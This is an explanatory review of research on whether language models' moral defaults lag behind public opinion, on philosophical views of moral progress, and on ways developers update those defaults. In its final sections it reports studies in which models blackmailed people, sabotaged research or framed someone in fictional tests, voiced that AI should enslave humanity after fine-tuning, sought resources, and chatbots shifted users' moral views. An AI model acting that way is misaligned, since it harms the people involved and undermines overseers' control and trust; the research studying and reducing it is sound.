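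On the second axis, no model was behind. Gemini had no measurable error, while Claude, GPT-5.5 and Qwen placed countries 0.04 to 0.12 units further towards self-expression than the latest survey did. Some of that difference could be real change since the survey, which in many countries took place around 2018. If a model were stuck at one earlier date, it should be behind on both axes.

The models also seem to describe people as more liberal about sex and abortion than they are. Their average rating for homosexuality was 4.3 on the ten-point scale, compared with 3.6 among the people surveyed, and for abortion it was 4.1 compared with 3.2. These averages weight countries differently, so the gaps are approximate.

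### Change and reversal

Snapshot alignment means matching a society's values at one recent date, and change alignment means tracking how those values change. The models were much better at snapshot alignment. They understated change in the countries whose values shifted steadily, but overstated it in the four stable countries, compared with the surveys.

A model could do fairly well here by assuming that every society gradually becomes more secular and tolerant. To test for this, Daryani and colleagues compared each model's shifts for a country with the country's actual shifts in the same period, and then in a different period. If a model has learned when a country changed, its shifts should match the correct period better. Gemini passed every version of this test and Qwen passed none. Claude and GPT-5.5 passed some, with the clearest results in countries that had four surveys.

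Reversals were the hardest changes for the models to reproduce. Of the seven apparent reversals, a separate index of values confirmed six: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. The researchers counted a model as reproducing a reversal if it showed the country turning sharply at the right survey and moving at least half as far as it really did. Across the six countries, the four models succeeded in 4 of 24 cases: Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. Claude also showed Zimbabwe turning back at the right time, but moving only 19% of the real distance.

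Missing a reversal is a different error from lagging behind. If a country was becoming more liberal and then reversed course, a model that continues the earlier trend will describe its people as more liberal than they are.

### The same question in two different years

A position on a map combines answers to several questions, and changes in some answers can hide changes in others. Saha and colleagues instead tested models on one question at a time. In France, for example, the share of people who agreed that society worries too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs fell from 46.5% in 2010 to 17.4% in 2020. The researchers asked six models to predict the full range of answers for each year, using prompts that were identical except for the date.

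A model might fail this test because it knows little about France, so the researchers first asked each model about every country without giving a year. They kept the three-quarters of cases in which the model's answer came closest to at least one real survey, which left 7,767 pairs of surveys for each model.

If a model tracks change, its 2010 prediction should be closer to the 2010 survey and its 2020 prediction closer to the 2020 survey. This happened in only 9–15% of the pairs in which opinion had shifted. In 80–87% of those pairs, both predictions were closer to the same survey.

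Depending on the model, both predictions were closer to the older survey in 38–42% of shifted pairs and to the newer survey in 41–45%. If the models simply lagged, both predictions should have been closer to the older survey far more often. The near-even split looks more like the result of a fixed picture of each country, with no consistent date.

DeepSeek-V3 gave identical answers for both years in more than half of the pairs where opinion had shifted moderately. GPT-5.4 did so least often of the six models, but where opinion had changed most, its predictions typically moved only about a quarter as far as people's answers had. When the models' predictions did change, they usually moved in the right direction, but for the largest shifts in opinion they typically moved only 26% to 40% as far as people's answers, depending on the model.

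A fixed picture of a society's values causes fewer errors where opinion is stable, because one answer can be right for both years. On World Values Survey questions with stable answers, the models were accurate for both years in 71% of pairs from Western countries and 72% from the Middle East and North Africa. Where opinion had shifted strongly, those figures fell to 35% and 16%. On questions about democracy, accuracy fell from 71% to 17%. A test on stable questions could therefore make a model look equally reliable everywhere, even if it tracks change much better in some places than in others.

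The answers without a date were also hard to place, leaning only slightly towards recent opinion. They came closest to the newest available survey in 46–48% of cases and to the oldest in 37–38%. Saha and colleagues compared one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with random choice. When there were only two surveys, its answer was closer to the newer one 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. With three or more, it was closest to the newest 36% of the time, against 31% by chance.

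### When the newest survey fits best on average

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models' answers to 75 questions with three waves of the World Values Survey, the first from 2005–2009 and the last from 2017–2022. The answers matched the last wave best, which seems to conflict with the results above. The researchers suggest this is because the people who rate answers during post-training hold present-day views and the internet has made recent opinions easier to collect.

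They asked the models to estimate "how humans may respond", without naming a country or a year. The results are therefore estimates about people in general, not measures of the models' own moral judgements.

The choice of countries also favoured the last wave. For each model, the researchers kept a country only if the model matched its answers in that wave about as well as the worldwide average did. Some of those matches will have been luck, which would not carry over to earlier waves. Three of the eight models matched too few countries to be included. A model with a generally liberal slant might also fit the last wave best because many countries have become more liberal, even if it had learned nothing about when they changed.

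Even so, the three studies largely agree. Liu and colleagues averaged the fit across countries, and when Daryani and colleagues did the same, the latest survey also fit all four models best. The studies disagree only when researchers count countries or questions one by one.

An invented example shows how both can be true. In one country, a model's answer is 0.10 units from the new survey and 0.30 from the old one. In each of two others, it is 0.20 from the new survey and 0.15 from the old one. The average distance is 0.17 for the new survey and 0.20 for the old one, so the new survey fits better on average even though the old one fits better in two of the three countries.

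### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's knowledge of a subject may effectively stop before its stated cutoff, at a date researchers call the effective cutoff. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, old copies of Wikipedia articles put this date about four years before that of the newest copy in the model's training text.

Van Adrichem and colleagues later found a much smaller gap for verb tenses, averaging ten months. The effective cutoff may therefore depend on what researchers measure, and neither result gives a cutoff for moral values.

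Old training text alone is unlikely to explain a seven-year lag behind the latest survey. If a model with a cutoff of January 2025 simply averaged text that was five years old on average, its picture of society would date from 2020, later than many countries' latest survey. For its picture to date from 2011, the text would have to be about 14 years old on average. That is possible if the training text includes many old books, but random error in the matching is a simpler explanation for at least part of the lag.

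### What models themselves judge right

Researchers can measure endorsed values by asking a model the survey question directly. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini how justifiable various acts were on the usual ten-point scale. They asked each question ten times in each language used for a country's survey and compared the average with the public's answers.

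GPT-4o mini was much harsher than the public about cheating on taxes, taking bribes, dodging fares and claiming benefits dishonestly. Its ratings were close to "never justifiable" almost everywhere. The comparison covers only recent opinion, so it does not show that the model's norms are old. To call the gap a lag, researchers would have to show that the public once condemned these acts as strongly and then became more lenient. A model might also give strict answers because its developers trained it to discourage fraud.

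The model's answers were generally more permissive of political violence than the public's. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex varied less between countries than people's views did, and clustered around views typical of Western countries. A gap between such a model and the public in a non-Western country may therefore reflect where the model's norms come from rather than how old they are.

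This makes it hard to say whether a model is ahead of the public or behind it, because that depends on which public counts as its source society. A model's answer about divorce could match public opinion in one country today and in another twenty years ago, but never have matched it in a third. Vicario and colleagues also tested only one small model from an earlier generation, so their figures may not apply to current ones.

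*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major developers with a nationally representative human sample, using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. The models differed from one another and from the public, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. If outdated training text were the main cause of the gap with the public, greater capability alone should not widen it. But the gap could also widen because a model's values had moved ahead of the public's.

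Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, found more agreement. They gave moral scenarios to models on six platforms, and the resulting profiles were mostly stable, both within each model and between models. A model with fixed weights should give stable answers, so stability within a model doesn't show whether the next version will answer the same way.

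Versions of a model can differ considerably on other measures. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Trustworthiness scores changed between generations by more than chance would explain. The tests do not measure moral values as such, but the changes are a reason not to assume that a result for one version holds for its successor.

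Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), addresses the same question for moral values. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* offers some evidence on political views. It describes a study in which ChatGPT's answers moved to the right, though the study could not isolate every possible cause. Such a shift might bring a model closer to public opinion or take it further away. Determining which requires polls from the same dates, on the same questions and in a country that can reasonably count as the model's source society.

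### Checking the four predictions

The first prediction was that a model with a later cutoff would have a later matched year. The closest test is Saha and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o, from 2024, with GPT-5.4, from 2026. Without a date in the prompt, GPT-4o came closest to the newest survey in 47.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 45.9%, so the later model was no more up to date by this measure. But the newest surveys date from 2022 at the latest, and both models could have learned from later text, so the results can't show which has the more recent picture. The comparison also measures represented values after post-training, whereas the prediction concerns moral defaults before it.

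These studies do not test the second prediction, that older text should mean a longer lag, because the researchers compared finished models that differ in size, developer and post-training as well as in their text. A fair test would change only the mix of dates in the text.

Evidence for the third prediction, that errors should point towards the past, is mixed. Three of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested made countries look slightly too traditional, but three also placed them too far towards self-expression. In the pairs that Saha and colleagues studied, both predictions were closer to the newer survey slightly more often than to the older one. Neither pattern fits a model stuck at one past date. Nearly all of these countries had been moving towards self-expression, so a liberal slant could explain the errors in that direction better than a lag.

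The fourth prediction was that, after post-training, the date of the sample answers should matter more than the cutoff. Liu and colleagues explain the good fit with recent opinion by saying that present-day raters shaped the answers, and Bhatia and colleagues found that early post-training quickly sets a model's positions. Both are consistent with the prediction, but neither study varied the date of the answers while keeping the rest of the training the same.

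## When an old norm is a fault and when it is not

A model that disagrees with today's opinion polls may be out of date without being wrong. Calling its old default a fault requires some view of what the default ought to follow. The obvious candidate is the present norms of its source society, and the argument for following them has three premises:

1. Norms change for reasons.
2. The people whom a model affects are entitled to current standards.
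3. An outdated default imposes a view that few people still hold.

The first premise fits many cases, such as South Africa's male-only inheritance rule, which lost its justification when heirs stopped supporting the household. But norms also change through fear, propaganda and fashion.

The second premise is too broad. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applicants, and the model marks down married women because it learned from 1930s text that wives should not take paid work. A rejected applicant can rightly complain that this is unfair, but she could have made the same complaint in 1936, when most Americans shared that view of wives. Current standards give her a further claim only if she has relied on them, for example by training for a career because employers now hire wives.

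The third premise is true of a model like talkie, whose verdict against interracial marriage hardly any American now shares. It is seldom true of a model that is only a few years behind. In the earlier invented example, approval was 46% in the model and 60% in the society, so 40% of people still held the older view. A model gives the same default to everyone who asks, which lends that view more weight than any one person could, but this objection applies to any default, including a current one.

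### Exiles, revolutions and panics

Spain's Second Republic gave women the vote in 1931 and legalised divorce in 1932. After Franco won the civil war in 1939, his government abolished divorce and free elections, and many Republicans fled to France and Mexico. An exile in Mexico City who still believed in both in 1960 held the norms of 1936 Spain and would count as frozen on the measure used for emigrants. The retention share is the same whether the source society has since gained a liberty or lost one. Yet Spaniards voted freely again in 1977 and regained divorce in 1981, and few people would now say that the exile should have adopted the norms of Franco's Spain.

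Iranians who emigrated shortly before the 1979 revolution left a country where a recent law had set the minimum age of marriage for girls at 18. The new government suspended the law and later lowered the age to nine. Emigrants who kept the older standard were therefore more liberal than the new government. This difference may partly be a founder effect, since many early emigrants were wealthy and secular. The comparison is also with a government whose rules many people in Iran never accepted.

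A defender of tracking could therefore say that a model should follow what people believe, whatever their government enforces. This deals with much of the problem in both countries. But people in a dictatorship may hide their views from interviewers, and censors remove dissent from the text a model learns from, so a developer would struggle to find out what people there believe.

Sometimes the public supports a wrong. In March 1942, three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, a poll of Americans found that about 93% approved of moving Japanese people who were not citizens away from the Pacific coast, and 59% approved of moving citizens of Japanese descent. In 1988 the United States government apologised and paid compensation to the survivors. A model that tracked opinion month by month would have endorsed the removals while they were happening. Averaging opinion over several years would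 smooth out some panics, but it would not protect against a wrong that a majority accepts for generations. *ProgressGym* (2024) points out that methods that align models with people's present values are vulnerable to present moral blind spots.

### Conventions, professional standards and principles

How much current opinion matters depends on the kind of norm. For conventions such as terms of address, current use determines what is correct. Martin Luther King used "Negro" as the respectful word in 1963, but within about a decade many Black Americans preferred "Black", and the older word now sounds insulting. A model that still used it would be at fault even if it had learned the word from King. The principle that people should have a say in what others call them has not changed.

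Legal and professional standards also have to be current, but they are set by courts, legislatures and professions rather than by the public. When the Privy Council overturned Trinidad and Tobago's ban on gay sex in November 2026, any model that still described the ban as law became wrong that day, whatever Trinidadians thought. The ruling did not change whether gay sex was immoral. In medicine, 90% of doctors who answered a 1961 questionnaire at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers asked doctors at another American hospital the same questions in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. A model that learned the 1961 standard could advise a nurse to do something that would now count as misconduct.

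Principles are different because a majority can be mistaken about them. If most people in some country came to approve of torturing prisoners, a model that still condemned torture would be out of date there but not at fault, because cruelty is wrong even when most people approve of it.

Many norms combine several of these elements. talkie's defence of spanking rests on a factual claim, that it prevents worse behaviour, but later research has generally linked spanking with more misbehaviour. The verdict can therefore be criticised on its own terms, without citing how many parents now disagree with it. Separating a norm's factual claims from its principles often shows whether its age is the problem.

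### Moral progress

Some philosophers think that later norms can be better than earlier ones, which would give a model a reason to keep up with changes in norms. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher compares ethics to a technology that people invented to solve problems of living together. Progress consists of solving those problems and doesn't require a final moral truth. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he counts a change as progress if it would be supported in a discussion that included everyone the norm affects, where people knew the relevant facts and tried to accommodate each other. The abolition of slavery passes this test because it answered the complaints of people whom slaveholders had refused to hear. Franco's government silenced the people who objected to its ban on divorce, so the ban presumably fails. But nobody can hold this ideal discussion, and people will disagree about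 how it would end.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell focus on one kind of improvement, the growth of "inclusivist" morality, which extends moral concern beyond one's own group. They defend it against "evoconservatives", who think evolution left people with a group-centred morality that narrowly limits such concern. Buchanan and Powell reply that the standard evolutionary account cannot explain how inclusive many people's morality has already become.

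Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, widespread and stable only when conditions are favourable. They argue that people can lose it if harsh conditions return, and their closing chapter describes further progress as neither inevitable nor perhaps even probable. The removals of 1942 fit this account, since fear of attack narrowed the group whose rights Americans were willing to respect. On this view, a model should follow a society when its moral concern widens and resist when it narrows. Someone who thinks loyalty to one's own group matters more than inclusiveness will reject that standard.

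### Inherited norms and relativism

Traditionalists start from the premise that any one generation knows little. Edmund Burke and, later, Friedrich Hayek argued that inherited customs can contain lessons from long experience that nobody could fully put into words. A custom may therefore serve a purpose that a reformer has failed to see.

The best examples are practical. People in many parts of Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash before grinding it. For centuries nobody knew that this releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. When people elsewhere adopted maize without the treatment, pellagra often followed.

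This is a reason to look for a norm's purpose before discarding it, and to doubt that the newest norm is always the best. It is a weaker defence of a model's old defaults than it seems, and a traditionalist could reasonably distrust them for two reasons. Families who live by a custom can notice when it stops working and adjust it, as South African families did when widows kept the land, but a model with fixed weights cannot. A model's default may also blend many people's customs into one that no community has ever lived by.

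Relativists hold that moral judgements are true or false only relative to some group's standards. In the simplest version, whatever a society now accepts is right for that society. This seems to make every outdated default a mistake, but it also makes every reformer, including the first people to oppose slavery, mistaken until the majority agrees. Relativists can reply that a reformer may appeal to values the society already holds but applies inconsistently. David Wong defends a more moderate relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that some moralities are inadequate, because any morality has to make cooperation possible, but that more than one can be good enough.

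A relativist could say that if Greek Australians have their own standards, the dowry customs of Adelaide in 1975 were not a mistaken version of those in Athens. But a model has no community in that sense, so the relativist would still have to choose one for it.

### Tradition and stable climates

The idea that tradition is useful when conditions stay the same can be tested. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) began *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* with a mathematical model of a society whose members choose between two actions. The action that suits the current environment has a payoff of β, and the other has a payoff of −β. Each generation has a probability Δ of experiencing a shock, after which both actions are equally likely to be the right one. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation. Everyone else finds out which action is right, which reduces their payoff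 by κ.

Copying works only if the knowledge it passes on is still correct, so it pays less as shocks become more common. It also pays less as more people do it, because fewer people are checking. The population settles where the two strategies pay equally well:

share of traditionalists = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

If β is 10 and κ is 4, the share of people who follow tradition is 83% when a shock hits one generation in ten and 36% when a shock hits three in ten. It falls to zero when a shock hits four in ten or more.

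To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used reconstructions of temperatures from 500 to 1900, based on tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence. They divided the period into seventy generations of twenty years and measured how much the average temperature varied between generations in the places where each people's ancestors had lived. They then compared this variation with answers to a World Values Survey question about how important tradition is to people.

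Across 74 countries, one standard deviation more climate instability was associated with a score for the importance of tradition that was 0.20 points lower on a six-point scale, or 36% of a standard deviation in the country averages, after adjusting for income, distance from the equator and other differences. Among people living in the same country but speaking different languages, the difference was only about 5% of a standard deviation in individual answers. In the United States, daughters of immigrant mothers from countries with more unstable climates were less likely to marry someone of the same origin. One standard deviation more instability lowered the rate by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 32%.

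Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) replicated *Understanding cultural persistence and change* in a paper of the same name, checking the results based on individuals against the original article's descriptions. They reported 26 coding mistakes and could correct 14 of them. For example, the data counted Native American children under five as not speaking an Indigenous language at home, although the recent censuses had not asked about them. After the corrections, 9 of the 17 main estimates they re-examined were no longer distinguishable from zero.

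Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, had replied to an earlier draft of the replication that their tables were correct and their conclusions held. They conceded that some of their wording was imprecise and that the marriage data included a small group of unmarried couples. Their main objection was that the proposed corrections dropped everyone without a metropolitan area code, which removes rural America and most Native Americans from the sample. This objection is strong for the Native American results, but it does not answer the point about young children. The marriage result for immigrants' daughters barely changed when Bertoli and colleagues corrected the one mistake they could fix there, while most of the results on immigrants' languages weakened. The replication did not re-examine the comparison between countries.

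Even if every estimate is right, the finding is about when people value tradition and doesn't show that their traditions are good. The mathematical model measures benefit as success in an environment, and a cruel custom could bring a lot of success. For language models, the finding suggests asking whether the conditions that once made an old norm useful still exist.

Giuliano and Nunn also found that in the North American data, which are precise enough to separate single years, more year-to-year variation in drought tended to go with stronger attachment to tradition. They suggest that short-term noise makes it harder to learn what works. Opinion polls are noisy too, so a sudden shift in them is a poor reason to abandon a norm.

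### Whose present counts

Societies do not all change in the same direction, so "present norms" may not be a single standard. If 90% of people approve of divorce in one country and 10% in another of the same size, the average is 50%, which describes neither country. Weighting countries by how much text they produce would give the most influence to the people who write most online.

The best guide to which conventions or laws apply is usually the place where the answer will be used. A woman in Cape Town who asks who inherits her brother's house needs current South African law, wherever the model's training text came from. A Greek Australian planning a wedding in Adelaide probably wants to know what guests there expect, which may differ from what guests in Athens expect.

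Local opinion is a poor guide when the norm denies something basic to the person asking. A gay Ugandan who asks a model for advice needs to know that some homosexual offences carry the death penalty in Uganda, but that does not mean the model should adopt the moral view behind the law. People who disagree about homosexuality will disagree about this example too. A developer who refuses to take a side has to make the model neutral, and some users on both sides will see neutrality as a moral failure.

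### When people learn norms from models

Another problem with tracking current norms is that the model may influence them, as several experiments suggest. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), some participants talked with a model built to favour moral rules and others with one built to favour the best overall consequences. Compared with a control group, each group moved towards its model's principles by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 200 participants, conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns.

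*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting effect. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. The low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and were at 7.0 after two weeks.

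Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. The comparison scenarios averaged 5.4, so they would not have revealed such a drift. Teng and colleagues say that further checks ruled it out. The chatbot was also trying to persuade, so the size of the effect does not indicate how much influence an ordinary model's defaults have.

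Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, asked what happens when users and models influence each other. Their worry resembles the early warnings about "value-lock", but they add a mechanism. A user tells a model what they believe, the developer trains the model on such conversations, and the model later repeats the belief to the user, who takes it as independent confirmation and so counts the same evidence twice.

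They worked this out for a group of N members, one model and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Let λ₁ be how much the model trusts each person's belief and λ₂ how much each person trusts the model's, where 1 means as much as their own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 on each side is enough. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

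The condition is harder to meet if the model gives each person less weight as the number of people grows. If it averages 100 people equally, λ₁ is 0.01, and the group locks in only if people trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink in larger groups, and that fact-checking and other independent sources counteract lock-in. Their theorem also concerns questions with a true answer, so a relativist could accept that opinions converge but deny that they converge on a mistake.

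They then had a small language model play 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" on four controversial topics. The authority's opinions came from the group itself. After 200 rounds, the group converged near one extreme on every topic. Some convergence was to be expected, since nobody in the simulation received new evidence.

Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations by 167,062 people over about a year, to measure how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in real users' messages were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The data gave more support to a second prediction, that variety would turn downward when OpenAI replaced one version of a model with another. On the main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, the results on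 all six measures were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. Their measure of variety mostly reflects which subjects people raise, so two users who argue opposite sides of abortion add little to it. OpenAI listed the same knowledge cutoff, September 2021, for all three versions of GPT-3.5, so any newer human opinions in the later versions must have come from post-training.

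*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives another reason for caution, although it was not a reply to Qiu and colleagues. It compared a later edition of WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat contained far more expert users and automated requests. Individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits, and most of the change in the whole population came from newcomers who behaved differently. A fall in variety on WildChat could likewise come from a change in who was using it. Qiu and colleagues had removed many automated requests and checked individual users, which weakens this objection but does not fully answer it.

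The evidence that models are already narrowing people's values is thin, but even modest influence would complicate the idea of tracking. Suppose approval of some practice would rise by one point a year without a model's influence, but each year people also move 5% of the way towards the view of a model fixed at 46%. If approval starts at 60%, the pull is 0.7 points in the first year, so approval rises by only 0.3. The pull grows as the gap widens, and approval levels off at 66%, where the pull cancels the one-point rise. Later surveys would show that the model had stopped falling behind, but only because its influence had stopped approval from rising.

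Updating the model every year would remove most of that drag, but it would also create the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, in which the model learns from people who learned from it. In Giuliano and Nunn's model, copying has no benefit once everyone copies without checking. To judge whether a new norm is an improvement, a developer therefore needs evidence besides its popularity, such as how it affects the people who live under it.

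## Ways of updating a model's moral defaults

Suppose that 60% of people in the source society approved of some practice in 2021, when a model's training text ended, and that 70% approve in 2026. Post-training had matched the model to public opinion in 2021, so it approved in 60% of its answers when users asked about the practice in various ways, and it still does. The developer has looked into why opinion changed, finds the reasons good and wants the model to match current opinion. Two points a year is fast, but American support for legalising marijuana rose faster in the years after 2006.

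The developer could release a new model, train the old one further or rewrite the principles behind its training. It could also supply current information in each conversation, or try to teach the model which way norms are moving.

### Replacing the model

A new model is trained from scratch on newer text and goes through a new round of post-training. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but companies spend that mainly to make their models more capable, so updating the moral defaults at the same time would add little to the cost.

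Companies now release new versions of their models several times a year. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and had reached version 5.2 by December 2026, with 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 in between. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 within 2026. A new version doesn't always involve new pretraining text, because a company can also make one by giving an existing model more post-training, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-3.5.

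Training a model on newer text may not change its default. If the text is five years old on average and the developer adds no sample answers about the practice, a model with a 2026 cutoff will approve of the practice in about 60% of its answers, the same as the old model. To reach 70%, the developer has to write up-to-date sample answers again. The only comparison so far, between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, did not show that the newer model was more up to date.

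Old models also stay in use after their successors arrive. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after its release, but kept it available to paying users.

Nobody can retire a model once people have downloaded its weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and researchers were still running experiments on it in October 2026. A school or clinic that installed such a model has no particular reason to replace it while it works. If opinion on the invented practice keeps rising at the same pace, a downloaded copy of the 2021 model will be 20 points behind by 2031.

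Replacement resembles cohort replacement among people, only faster, and the downloaded copies are like members of an old generation who never die.

### Training the same model further

Developers can also adjust the weights of a model that is already in use. In continual preference learning, they keep collecting people's ratings of the model's answers and regularly train it on the new ratings. Value editing aims to change the model's position on one matter without changing anything else.

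Updating a model can take very little time and computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in a model, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily). Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods reduced the faults significantly while largely preserving the model's general abilities, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But all ten faults had public tests that the agents could use to measure progress. For an outdated norm, a developer would have to build the test first, most likely from survey questions.

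Moving a default is easier than stopping it in the right place. Much post-training rewards some answers more than others and penalises the model for straying too far from its starting point. Dierking and colleagues set out what this does in theory to two opposing views. If approving answers all earn the same extra reward, then

odds of approval after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

Here Δ is the extra reward and β is how freely the model may move. The old model approves 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A βΔ of 0.44 raises approval to 70%, as the developer intended, but a βΔ of 2 raises it to 92% and a βΔ of 4 to 99%. A developer who rewards approving answers because most people now approve can end up with a model that almost never disapproves. At 99%, the model would be 29 points from the public's 70%, compared with ten points before the update.

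As a remedy, Dierking and colleagues propose a method called stance-distribution matching. The developer decides how often each view should appear. During training, another model judges which view each answer expresses, and the training penalises any drift of the overall mix away from the target. In theory the result is a compromise between the reward and the target:

share of a view ∝ (its share under the reward alone)^(1 − α) × (its target share)^α

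The weight α runs from 0, where only the reward counts, to 1, where only the target does. If the reward alone would produce 99% approval, the target is 70%, and α is 0.9, the model ends up at 77% approval. In a preliminary test on one small model, the method moved the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the reward pushed the model to one side on another value.

Even a model that matched a 70% approval rate exactly would tell three in ten users that the practice is wrong, depending on chance or how they worded the question. Its answers would reflect the public as a whole, but this is a strange way to answer any one user. On a contested practice, a developer might reasonably prefer a model that always describes both views. Such a model would have no approval rate to compare with the public's.

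Further training can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews several cases. In one, training a model to write insecure code made it express hostile views on unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. In another, training on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Jerry Kaplan, who wrote the review, then trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made the models more likely to seek resources for themselves and to comply with dangerous requests. Correct advice had a far smaller effect.

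Sample answers about an ordinary change in opinion should be closer to the correct advice than to the harmful advice. Still, two of Kaplan's findings show how a developer could miss a side effect. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not move because the change was concentrated in a few of them. With reasoning switched off, one model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share of the advice it had learned from grew, but when it could reason before answering, they looked unchanged until that share reached 90%.

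The closest human equivalent to updating a model's moral defaults is an adult permanently changing their mind. Surveys suggest that, on most questions, few people do this within a few years, whereas a model's defaults can change in an afternoon.

### Rewriting the principles

Some developers write a document describing how their models should behave and use it in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The 2023 version was a list of short principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and others on Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company replaced it with an 84-page text. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, describes the new approach as an attempt to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" instead of hard-coding rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses that the document explains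 the company's intentions and the reasons for them.

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. A revision in February 2025 put more weight on users' freedom to discuss contested subjects, and one in December 2025 added principles for users under 18. Each version is dated, and Dierking and colleagues cite one from 18 August 2026.

Most of this guidance concerns how a model should treat people and weigh considerations, so a ten-point change in approval of one practice would not normally call for an amendment. The developer in the example could add a rule about the practice, but a document with a rule for every practice would soon be as long and as dated as a legal code. The developer could instead revise a broader principle, such as one on personal freedom, and rely on training to apply the change to the practice.

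The main question about this method is whether training carries over in this way, and the best evidence comes from research on misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from fictional situations in which Anthropic's models had sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they instead trained on new examples in which the AI behaved just as well but also explained its ethical reasons, the rate was about 3%.

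Examples less similar to the test worked even better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

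Training a model on text about the constitution also worked. Kutasov and colleagues had models write documents about its content and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained another model on them as ordinary text. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents and stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training with rewards.

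These results suggest that, for the invented practice, explaining why opinion changed would work better than supplying many approving answers. But the researchers wanted the blackmail rate as low as possible, because almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong. For a practice that 30% of people still oppose, one-sided explanations could cause the same overshoot as a large reward.

A model can also learn what its principles are supposed to be without adopting them. After the training on documents, Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked the model what "Claude" believes than when they asked what "you" believe. Similarly, a model could learn and correctly report that its developer now accepts the practice, while its own default stayed near 60%.

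Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents of this kind can change what a model learns from later examples. They trained models first on texts discussing a specification, then on sample answers. Two models trained on identical sample answers could end up with different values, depending on which specification the texts discussed. A developer might therefore save a good deal of work by keeping many of its old sample answers and changing the texts that come before them.

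Other evidence is less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who leads the writing on the priorities of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, is describing the company's wider experience, whereas Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data on a few kinds of misconduct and picked out the ones that worked. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that a developer should expect a revised principle to fail in some settings until tests show otherwise.

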